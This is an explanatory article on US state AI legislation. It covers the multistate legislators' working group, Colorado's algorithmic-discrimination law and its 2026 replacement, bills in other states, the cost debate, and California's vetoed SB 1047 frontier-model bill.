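# Algorithmic-discrimination bills and frontier-model safety bills in the US states: the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

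## The working group and the two kinds of state AI bill

Since 2023, US state legislators have pursued two broad kinds of AI bill. Algorithmic-discrimination bills regulate the use of AI in decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Frontier-model safety bills regulate the building of the most powerful models and are meant to keep those models from contributing to a catastrophe such as a biological attack. A regional bank that scores loan applicants with purchased software would have duties under a discrimination bill but not under a frontier bill. A leading AI laboratory could have duties under both, because employers and lenders use its general-purpose models.

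Colorado enacted the first broad algorithmic-discrimination law in May 2024. The main frontier-model safety measures are California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, its successor SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Many of the discrimination bills trace back to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of legislators chaired by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. A political dispute arose in 2025 over how much of the bills' text the network itself had produced.

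### Terms

*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment of a protected group or unlawful differential impact on it. A *consequential decision* significantly affects a person's access to, or terms of, work, credit, housing, education, health care or similar services. A *high-risk AI system* makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. The *developer* builds or substantially modifies the system, and the *deployer* uses it in its business.

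*The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, identifies the duties common to most of these bills. The deployer owes a *duty of reasonable care*, meaning that it must take the precautions a prudent party would take against foreseeable discrimination. It must also write an *impact assessment*, which analyzes the system's purpose, data, discrimination risks and safeguards, and notify the person concerned. A landlord who screens tenants with a scoring program would therefore have to examine the program for bias, record the examination in writing, and tell applicants that a program contributed to the decision. The program's developer would have to give the landlord enough information to do this.

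The reach of an algorithmic-discrimination bill depends on how it defines "substantial factor". The policy analyst Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, described an employer who filters résumés with ChatGPT and then picks the new hire personally. The software has not made the final decision, but it has determined which résumés the employer reads. A narrow definition would let the employer escape the law with a cursory human review, as advocates complained about New York City's 2021 law on hiring software. A broad definition might cover an employer who only advertises a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

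The frontier bills apply according to the size of the model and its developer rather than how the model is used. A *frontier model*, in the California and New York laws, is a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, and it has the heaviest duties under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from a frontier model. Some bills use *critical harm* for the damage itself, with differing thresholds. *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it threatens both kinds of bill. In New York, a *chapter amendment* is a follow-up bill that changes a law in ways the governor and the legislature agreed on when the governor signed it.

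### From privacy talks to a network of 200 lawmakers

The working group grew out of state efforts to pass data-privacy laws, Maroney told Pluribus News (*Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*). Technology companies had complained "loud and clear" about a patchwork of state privacy laws. Maroney wanted legislators to agree early on common concepts and definitions for AI, and then let each state tailor its own bill.

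Accounts of the starting date differ. The group's open letter dates the collaboration from 2022, but Maroney first told Pluribus News in May 2023 of plans to convene a group, and more than 60 lawmakers from over half the states began meeting that September. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, became involved at about the same time. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (2025) that several lawmakers asked the Forum in 2023 to act as an independent facilitator. The most likely explanation is that 2022 refers to informal talks among the privacy legislators and 2023 to regular meetings.

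In late 2023, Pluribus News' *Conn. Sen. James Maroney, AI working group co-founder* (2023) described the group's initial stated aim as a shared understanding of AI and some common definitions for legislators to use in their own bills. Maroney's ambitions soon went beyond definitions. *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium*, a notice from NewDEAL Leaders, a network of Democratic state and local officials, reported the hope that over a dozen states would pass bills following the group's guidelines.

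The group worked for about a year with little publicity before the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced it on 21 October 2024 as a bipartisan coalition of over 200 state lawmakers from more than 45 states. Any state legislator, state official or current staff member could join. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed sessions for lawmakers and staff. All sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to attribute what they hear, according to the group's page on the Forum's website, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. The page lists privacy, enforcement, workforce development and non-consensual intimate images among the group's topics, but not catastrophic risk from frontier models.

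A steering committee of seven Democratic legislators, three Republican legislators and an official from California's privacy regulator chose the topics and speakers. The last column of the table gives the discrimination measures that MultiState and Hyperdimensional counted in each member's state in early 2025.

| Member | State | Party | Discrimination measure in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. James Maroney (chair) | Connecticut | Democrat | SB 2 |
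| Sen. Shelley Hughes | Alaska | Republican | None listed |
| Maureen Mahoney, California Privacy Protection Agency | California | None given | Agency rules in preparation |
| Sen. Robert Rodriguez | Colorado | Democrat | SB 205, enacted 2024 |
| Rep. Fiona McFarland | Florida | Republican | None yet; MultiState expected one |
| Sen. Katie Fry Hester | Maryland | Democrat | SB 936 |
| Rep. Steve Elkins | Minnesota | Democrat | None listed |
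| Rep. Kristin Bahner | Minnesota | Democrat | None listed |
| Sen. Kristen Gonzalez | New York | Democrat | AB 768 / SB 1962 |
| Rep. Giovanni Capriglione | Texas | Republican | HB 1709 |
| Del. Michelle Maldonado | Virginia | Democrat | HB 2094 |

On 12 December 2024 the group published an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation* (2024), through the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Sixty-two legislators from 32 states signed it. They expected Congress to do nothing, and pointed to online privacy, where the last major federal law dated from 1998. In the text IAPP printed, the signatories agreed that state AI policy should rest on strong consumer privacy laws, that consumers have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and that humans must be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or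 manage critical infrastructure.

All of this belongs to the discrimination and consumer-protection side, apart from the mention of critical infrastructure. The letter lists "loss of control" among the public's worries about AI, but it proposes nothing on frontier models. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who later sponsored the RAISE Act, signed the letter, but Scott Wiener, the California senator behind SB 1047, did not.

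The signatories also promised draft model legislation by the beginning of January, but said that a model bill from some members would not imply endorsement by any other member or by the steering committee. In Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024), however, Maroney said that month that the working group itself would unveil a model bill. It would then take public comment on that bill alongside a Texas proposal from Capriglione, which might serve as a model for Republican states.

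The public sessions took place on 27 January 2025, two weeks later than Maroney had planned. The agenda listed fifteen speakers, eight of them from technology companies or their trade associations. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025), written by one of the consumer advocates who testified, complained that the industry speakers had offered ways to weaken the bills. It overstated their share of the speakers as "the vast majority".

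Much of the argument was over definitions. Testifying for the Software & Information Industry Association, Abbate (2025) called the model text a "thoughtful approach" but wanted "algorithmic discrimination" limited to measurable, demonstrable harm, and the duty to inform consumers limited to deployers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) instead urged lawmakers to adopt broad definitions without loopholes and to give individuals a right to sue.

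### Who wrote the bills

Ball (2025), a critic of the working group, wrote in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that the discrimination bills "seem to have emerged" from the group, since the sponsors in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas all sat on its steering committee. The next month, in Hyperdimensional, he argued that nearly every legislator on the committee had introduced such a bill, and that the bills had similar mechanisms and often identical wording. Forum staff had published op-eds supporting the bills, and legislators had publicly thanked them.

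Ball also compared Virginia's bill with the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI according to the risk of each use. Both texts exempt a system intended to "perform a narrow procedural task", and they list the remaining exemptions in the same order and in nearly the same words. He concluded that the Forum's role was largely to bring European technology regulation to American statehouses, but conceded that nobody could say who had "led" the creation of the bills.

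Polonetsky answered critics of the Future of Privacy Forum in a statement on 25 February 2025. He said that lawmakers drove the agenda and the Forum was a neutral facilitator. He also said the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to Polonetsky, over 90% of the Forum's funding came from the private sector, and no government grant had paid for the working group.

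In a letter of 7 April published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, still asserted that the Forum had helped develop the Colorado, Virginia and Texas measures. He demanded the names of everyone at the Forum who had worked with the group, and a list of its meetings since January 2024. The letter cites the Forum's public comments on Connecticut's bill and its article on Colorado's law, but no draft or other document in which Forum staff supplied bill text.

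Maroney and Rodriguez wrote the core of the common text, and the working group improved and circulated it. Future of Privacy Forum's notice for the January hearings, *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), described the "High-Risk AI" framework as based on legislation the two had drafted. Maroney's bill came first and served as the model for Colorado's. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) reported that he had created it with the help of an informal working group of dozens of legislators. Consumer Federation of America's account of the hearing also mentions a draft framework meant for legislators elsewhere to use. The Forum's web page stated that the group "does not aim to advance specific policies", which is hard to reconcile with Maroney's announcement that the group would unveil a model bill.

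Ball was right that the bills resemble one another, but his claim about the committee was too broad. His list of 2025 bills, together with Colorado's law, covers the home states of five of the committee's ten legislators. Including New York's bill, which MultiState counted, raises that to six. But his list also includes Iowa and Nebraska, which had no legislator on the committee or among the open letter's signatories. Colorado's law was already public by then, so legislators in any state could have copied it.

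Abbate testified that Capriglione's Texas bill largely aligned with Colorado's law and with European policy, and Capriglione had sat on the committee with Colorado's sponsor. Borrowing from colleagues would explain the similarities without any help from the Forum, and nothing public contradicts the Forum's denial. The overlap with the AI Act is good evidence that somebody copied from it, but it doesn't show who.

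The Forum's claim to have been only a facilitator is weaker. In its 2024 report on state AI legislation, the Future of Privacy Forum wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals" besides helping to convene the group. Advising on proposals goes beyond administration, though it is not the same as writing them. Outsiders cannot tell whether staff ever suggested particular clauses, because the sessions were closed and held under the Chatham House Rule.

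### After the Forum's withdrawal

Polonetsky ended his statement of 25 February by announcing that the Forum was withdrawing from the group. He wrote that misperceptions about the group were putting the Forum's non-partisan reputation at risk. In April, Maroney described the group as "on pause" and said the Forum had been "purely providing administrative support", according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills* (2025). He said a new entity, which he did not name, would help to convene the group.

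Members kept working together. In May, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, a broad form of preemption. Hester told reporters that members were preparing an open letter against it (Privacy Daily, *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, 2025). Maldonado saw the proposal as part of a concerted industry effort to stop state AI bills.

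Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy is the closest to a new convenor. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar 2025) announced that the center would first bring state legislators and their staff together on 26 September 2025. The forum has a familiar design, with a steering committee of legislators to guide the choice of topics and discussions under the Chatham House Rule. But attendance is by invitation only, an academic council advises, and the stated purpose is knowledge rather than "outcomes", with no mention of model bills.

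Princeton did not present its forum as a continuation of Maroney's group, and the announcement never mentions that group. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a "new multi-state legislative group" that would give legislators a fresh start. Describing Princeton as the working group's convenor therefore goes beyond what Princeton said. The forum replaces the working group in function, perhaps with many of the same people, though neither side has confirmed that.

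There is no public sign that the old working group met or produced a letter or model bill in 2026, or that there was a further meeting at Princeton. This is weak evidence that the work has stopped, since invitation-only sessions could easily leave no trace. Maroney remains active and has kept a tie to his former convenor. A Lawfare podcast listing from the end of 2025 places him on the leadership council of the Forum's Center for Artificial Intelligence. He also co-chairs a group with a confusingly similar name that belongs to the Connecticut legislature alone. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Connecticut’s AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026) reported its first meeting in September. The most visible new effort at coordination between states comes from governors. Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, began forming a bipartisan governors' group on AI around the start of October because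 Washington had not acted, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026). The legislators had given much the same reason in 2024.

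## The case for regulating automated decisions about people

Supporters of the discrimination bills argue that software already helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a loan, and that the people it screens out usually cannot see how. A rejected applicant may not know that a program scored her, what data it used, or whether the data was correct. Civil-rights law already forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex or age, whatever tools they use, but an applicant who does not know the tool was used has little chance of proving that it treated her unfairly.

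The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), a committee's account of the hearing on Maroney's SB 2, contains a typical argument for regulation. Tanya Hughes, who directs the state's human-rights commission, testified that AI systems learn from data shaped by past discrimination. A system can therefore reproduce that bias without anyone intending it to. The committee added that Connecticut expects people to make important decisions fairly and should hold AI systems to the same standard. Its bill would have required companies to look for bias before anyone complained.

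### Colorado's SB 24-205

Rodriguez's SB 24-205, which Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the only bill of this design to become law. Under the law, if a supermarket chain buys a program that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the chain is the deployer.

The vendor had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It had to summarize the training data for the chain, disclose the program's intended uses and known limits, and explain how it had tested for bias. It also had to describe its high-risk systems on its website. If it learned that the program had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the customers it knew of.

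The chain owed its own duty of reasonable care. It had to maintain a written risk-management program and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial change to the software. It had to tell applicants about the software before making a decision. Rejected applicants could learn the main reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. If the chain discovered discrimination, it too had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not need the risk-management program or the assessments.

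Because "reasonable care" is a vague standard, the law gave a company that had completed the required steps a *rebuttable presumption* that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would have needed evidence to overcome that presumption in a lawsuit, such as proof that the chain had kept using the program unchanged after its own assessment showed that the program unlawfully screened out older applicants. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The rejected applicant could not sue under it, though she kept her rights under older civil-rights laws.

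### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Polis signed the bill reluctantly, complaining of a "complex compliance regime", and asked the legislature to simplify it before it took effect. Governors in other states had similar doubts and did not sign such bills. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's SB 2 in 2024 and again in 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, threatened a veto both times, and the House never voted on it.

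Lamont's economic-development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, presented the administration's objections at the 2025 hearing. According to the Connecticut General Assembly, he said the anti-discrimination provisions were unnecessary because the state could strengthen its existing rules instead. He feared that companies would leave the state rather than comply, and he preferred a regional approach if Congress did not act.

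In Virginia, Maldonado's HB 2094 passed both chambers in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March. He argued that existing law protected consumers and that the bill would burden small firms and startups most.

Capriglione's bill in Texas became law only after he removed most of what it shared with Colorado's. His first version, HB 1709, required reasonable care and impact assessments. The replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, forbids companies to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. A Texas lender whose program turns down one ethnic group far more often than another is therefore not liable under HB 149 unless the state can show that the lender intended to discriminate. The law does not cover the case Hughes described, in which a system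 discriminates by accident.

The resistance came from both parties. Two Democratic governors and one Republican governor worried about the cost to business, and the legislature that rewrote its own bill the most was Republican, as was the bill's sponsor.

### Advocates and industry

Consumer, labor and civil-rights groups agreed that the state should act, but many thought the bills were too lenient on companies. EPIC testified for SB 2 but proposed amendments, in line with its earlier call for the working group to adopt broad definitions and a private right to sue. The Connecticut branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) withheld its support pending "key changes", and the NAACP's state conference opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

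The ACLU's main complaint was that a company had to complete an impact assessment but did not have to correct the discrimination it found. The complaint is somewhat overstated, because the bill also contained a duty of care, and a company that knowingly left a bias in place would have had trouble showing that it had been careful. But the presumption of care favored companies with complete paperwork, and only the attorney general could challenge it.

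The American Federation of Teachers and the product-testing and advocacy group Consumer Reports both wanted individuals to have a right to sue. Consumer Reports also wanted to remove the provision that let companies escape penalties by fixing a violation. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, asked for detailed notices before a decision, because an applicant who learns of the software only after a rejection can no longer ask for a different process. The state AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, prioritized making the use of AI in public work a mandatory subject of bargaining with state employees' unions.

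Businesses were also divided. Workday, which sells human-resources software to large employers, endorsed the bill's framework, including its duties of care and the associated presumptions. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, supported risk programs and impact assessments and welcomed enforcement by the attorney general alone. It also praised Connecticut legislators for sharing information with other states, because it wanted rules that worked across markets.

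Support from these firms had limits. Workday asked for a narrower definition of "substantial factor" because it feared the broader one would cover low-risk tools. It objected to reporting the results of customers' ongoing tests, because a developer often has no access to customers' data after the sale. It also opposed some exemptions for deployers, arguing that a law should not put all the responsibility on the developer.

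The deployers wanted the opposite. Connecticut's hospitals asked for a health-care exemption, its independent colleges for their own, and the Connecticut Business and Industry Association for one covering small firms. So the split within industry was partly about who would do the work. A large software vendor can write one set of documents for all its customers, while a hospital has to examine each way it uses the software.

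Other groups rejected the whole approach. Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry association, argued that nobody could determine whether a tool or a human had caused a discriminatory outcome, and that notices and assessments might reveal business secrets. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called for wide freedom to innovate, with liability only for breaking long-standing consumer and discrimination laws. The State Privacy and Security Coalition, another business group, wanted to treat a system as high-risk only if no human reviewed its decisions, the same loophole that advocates had criticized in New York City's hiring law.

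Although Ball had accused the Future of Privacy Forum of bringing European rules to the states, in public it asked Maroney to regulate less. Its witness, Tatiana Rice, told the committee that the 2025 version of SB 2 was "significantly more expansive" than the one the Senate had passed the year before. She recommended a more targeted bill that borrowed from Colorado's and Virginia's.

### Do the costs exceed the benefits?

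In February 2025, Ball made the most developed economic argument against the bills in an article in Hyperdimensional. He estimated that compliance would cost companies roughly 5% to 17% of their AI spending, and judged the bills' benefits too modest to justify the cost.

The Center for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, produced the figures for the EU's AI Act, not for the state bills. According to Ball, it estimated that compliance could add up to 17% to corporate spending on AI, though 5% to 15% would be more normal. He applied the estimate to the states because their bills resemble the Act. For an employer that spends $200,000 a year on hiring software, an increase of 5% to 17% would mean an extra $10,000 to $34,000.

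The comparison could be wrong in either direction. The estimate predates ChatGPT and was based on AI systems with narrow purposes. Ball pointed out that each of a language model's countless possible uses might need an assessment, so the true cost could be higher. He also expected more lawsuits than in Europe, particularly in states that let individuals sue, though this concern hardly applies to Colorado, where only the attorney general could enforce the law. But the European figure may also be too high, because the AI Act imposes duties that the state bills lack, such as a formal conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market.

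A percentage also does not show which firms bear the cost. Writing an impact assessment for a hiring program takes about as long at a firm with 60 employees as at one with 6,000, so the small firm would spend a much larger share of its AI budget on it. This is a good reason for the exemptions that small businesses requested.

Chamber of Progress, an industry group opposed to Connecticut's SB 2, told the state's General Assembly that complying with the bill would cost about $224 million, or some $60 per resident. The group had an interest in a high number, but it explained the steps of its calculation to the committee.

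Supporters answered by pointing to the bill's design. The committee stressed that a company that reported and promptly fixed a problem would face no penalty, and that the attorney general would help small businesses comply. Matthew Wallace, head of the Connecticut software company VRSim, testified that his firm already counted AI testing among its development costs. He thought the added expense would be small because the bill required tests only for bias. But he was one business owner, and the committee's report contains no estimate from any supporter of how much discrimination the bill would prevent.

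Ball's evidence on the bills' benefits is weaker than his evidence on their costs. He cited a Washington Post survey of police departments that found eight false arrests caused by faulty facial recognition. Arrests are not among the consequential decisions these bills cover, so the number has little bearing on hiring or lending. He also discussed a hospital algorithm that recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from past spending, and conceded that some findings in the research on algorithmic bias were "quite damning". He argued that companies find many such faults in testing and that existing civil-rights and consumer law can deal with the rest.

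Who is right depends largely on that last claim. Enforcement after the fact works only if somebody notices the harm, and a job applicant whose résumé was unfairly ranked 400th does not know that something has gone wrong, as a wrongly arrested person would. If the supporters are right, a low number of known cases is poor evidence that the problem is small. Their argument is strongest for notices and explanations, which are fairly cheap and give people the information they need to use existing law. It is weaker for annual assessments and risk programs, which make up much of the cost and which the affected person never sees.

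### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's legislators had promised to improve SB 24-205 before it was due to take effect in February 2026, but the interested parties could not agree on how. According to Hyperdimensional, a state task force reported in January 2025 that it had found consensus only on "relatively minor" changes. The task force recorded "firm disagreement" over the meaning of "substantial factor" and could not settle the duty of care. According to Braidwood (2026), chief executive of the technology vendor GLACIS, a later bill, SB 25B-004, only moved the starting date to 30 June 2026.

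On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Colorado law. Its central argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), was that the law violates the First Amendment because a model's output is speech and a developer who must prevent algorithmic discrimination has to "embed the state's preferred views" in its systems. The complaint also invoked due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court had denied xAI a preliminary injunction against a California law on the disclosure of training data.

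The US Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, in keeping with a broader federal campaign against state AI laws. Its complaint alleged that SB 24-205 compelled and authorized discrimination by race, sex and religion, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado’s algorithmic discrimination law* (2026) explains. The reasoning is that a company liable for unequal outcomes may try to even out those outcomes by treating people differently by group. The law's definition of discrimination also excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool for the sake of diversity.

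No court has ruled on any of these arguments. Attorney General Phil Weiser agreed with the plaintiffs to a temporary halt. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already skeptical of the law. The state gave up little by agreeing, because Weiser did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until he had finished writing rules for it, according to the joint motion quoted in Proskauer (2026).

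A magistrate judge granted the request on 27 April. The *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026) requires xAI to file its motion for a preliminary injunction within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that motion. The order covers both SB 24-205 and any law that replaced it in the 2026 session.

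Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, less than three weeks later, on 14 May 2026, after both chambers had passed it by overwhelming majorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None beyond existing anti-discrimination law |
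| Risk programs and impact assessments | Mandatory for most deployers | None |
| Notice before a decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal with human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
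| Enforcement | Attorney general alone | Attorney general alone, usually after 60 days to fix the violation (until 2030) |

The supermarket chain could now meet the first duty with a clear notice on its job-application page. If it rejected an applicant, it would have to explain the decision and the program's part in it. The applicant could ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the result and may not simply defer to the software. The vendor would still have to document the program's training data, limits and proper use, but neither company would have to test the program for bias.

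SB 26-189 gives some help to people who sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault, and that a contract cannot shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other. The developer therefore keeps a financial reason to check for bias, though it is weaker and less certain than a direct legal duty.

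The argument over "substantial factor" in SB 24-205 has continued over "materially influences" in SB 26-189. The earlier law covered software that was capable of altering a decision, while the later one applies only if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. That is hard for an outsider to prove, so Weiser's draft rules of October 2026 presume that the score mattered if the hiring manager saw the applicant's low score and then rejected her. The chain can rebut this by showing that the manager reviewed her application independently.

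In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this rule "conflates correlation with causation". A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate program, and the rule would apply each time she did. The objection has some force, but it is reasonable to ask the employer for records of how its manager decided, because the employer has them and the applicant does not. Crenshaw also asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the state had published no estimate of the rules' costs. EPIC and two other advocacy groups told the attorney general that his draft would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

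The draft rules had a public hearing on 26 October. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for adopting them, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to take effect on that date. By early December there was no public sign of final rules, a motion from xAI or a ruling. Under the court's order, the time for xAI's motion runs from the adoption of the rules. Davis Wright Tremaine had counted from the signing of the new law and expected the motion by 11 June.

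If the attorney general adopts the rules at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file. In that case, companies will have to give Colorado consumers notices and explanations from January 1, but the state will be unable to penalize them for violations in the first weeks, or perhaps months if the court is slow. When xAI files, it will need a partly new case because its complaint challenged a duty to prevent discrimination that Colorado has since repealed.

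## The case for regulating frontier developers

Colorado's law addressed harm to one applicant at a time. Supporters of the frontier-model bills fear a single event that kills many people, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. Only a few companies can afford to train models that powerful, so a state could address the danger at its source by regulating only those firms. Supporters want rules before the first disaster because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the harm.

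They also doubt that competition will make the companies careful. A company that delays a model for three months of testing may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. One of the companies, Anthropic (2024), agreed in a summer 2024 letter on SB 1047 that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies, who listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction.

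### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to turn these worries into legal duties. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

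Suppose a laboratory planned to spend $150 million on computing for a model above the threshold. Before training began, it would have needed protection against theft and the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have needed a written safety and security protocol that described the tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol would have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the laboratory was following it, and the laboratory would have had to publish it, leaving out only sensitive passages.

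Before release, the laboratory had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and damage on that scale by a model that acted with little human supervision and committed what would be a crime for a human. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The laboratory could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

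SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care, the standard that Colorado had applied to hiring software a few months earlier. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. None of these factors was conclusive, so complete paperwork would not have created a presumption of reasonable care, although it did under Colorado's law.

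An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the laboratory would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could have sued for damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the model's computing cost, and 30% for a later violation. For the $150 million model, the maximum penalties would have been $15 million and $45 million.

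### Supporters and opponents in 2024

Three advocacy groups co-sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported it, according to Fortune (2024). The startup incubator Y Combinator and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did much of the technology industry.

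OpenAI (2024) objected mainly to regulation by a state rather than the federal government. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called weapons risks a matter of national security. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would dilute this expertise if they competed for the same few specialists. He also warned that companies might leave California. He accepted state laws on other subjects, including "potential bias in hiring".

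The argument about expertise is reasonable, but it depends on Congress acting. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on the same day that regulating at the federal level might be best in theory, but Congress would probably not act in time. That prediction has held so far. When New York finished its law in March 2026, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation.

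The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in AI startups, wrote on 2 August that the bill's thresholds would soon cover small firms. It said that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year and that several of its own startups had raised well over $100 million. The firm added that existing law prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks, that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the bill, and that company officers would risk prosecution for perjury.

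Some of these objections were out of date by the end of the month. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted that legislators had removed the perjury penalty and a proposed state Frontier Model Division. Under the final text, a startup that fine-tuned someone else's model counted as a developer only above the $10 million threshold.

Meta's complaint was harder to answer because Meta let outsiders download and alter its models. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Meta's Rob Sherman said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and called for safety tests for which no benchmarks existed. Wiener replied, correctly, that the bill did not ban open-source models, and its shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. But the developer still had to take reasonable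 care against critical harm from copies that others had altered. Meta could not recall a downloaded copy the way a company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous customer.

ThePrint reported that Google also expressed concerns in a letter to Wiener. Large companies criticized the bill's whistleblower protections much less. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about them in their lengthy letters.

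In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade groups called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. This was correct, but it does not answer supporters who want to act before anyone does.

Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. After legislators adopted many of its proposed amendments, it told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years. It liked the mandatory protocols and the link between a company's liability and the quality of its precautions. It still disliked the state's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and thought the time allowed for reporting incidents was too short.

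### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public a false sense of security.

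He also faulted the bill for not considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, played a part in critical decisions or used sensitive data. This resembles the approach of the discrimination bills. But he never mentions discrimination in the message, so it is weak evidence that he wanted a law like Colorado's.

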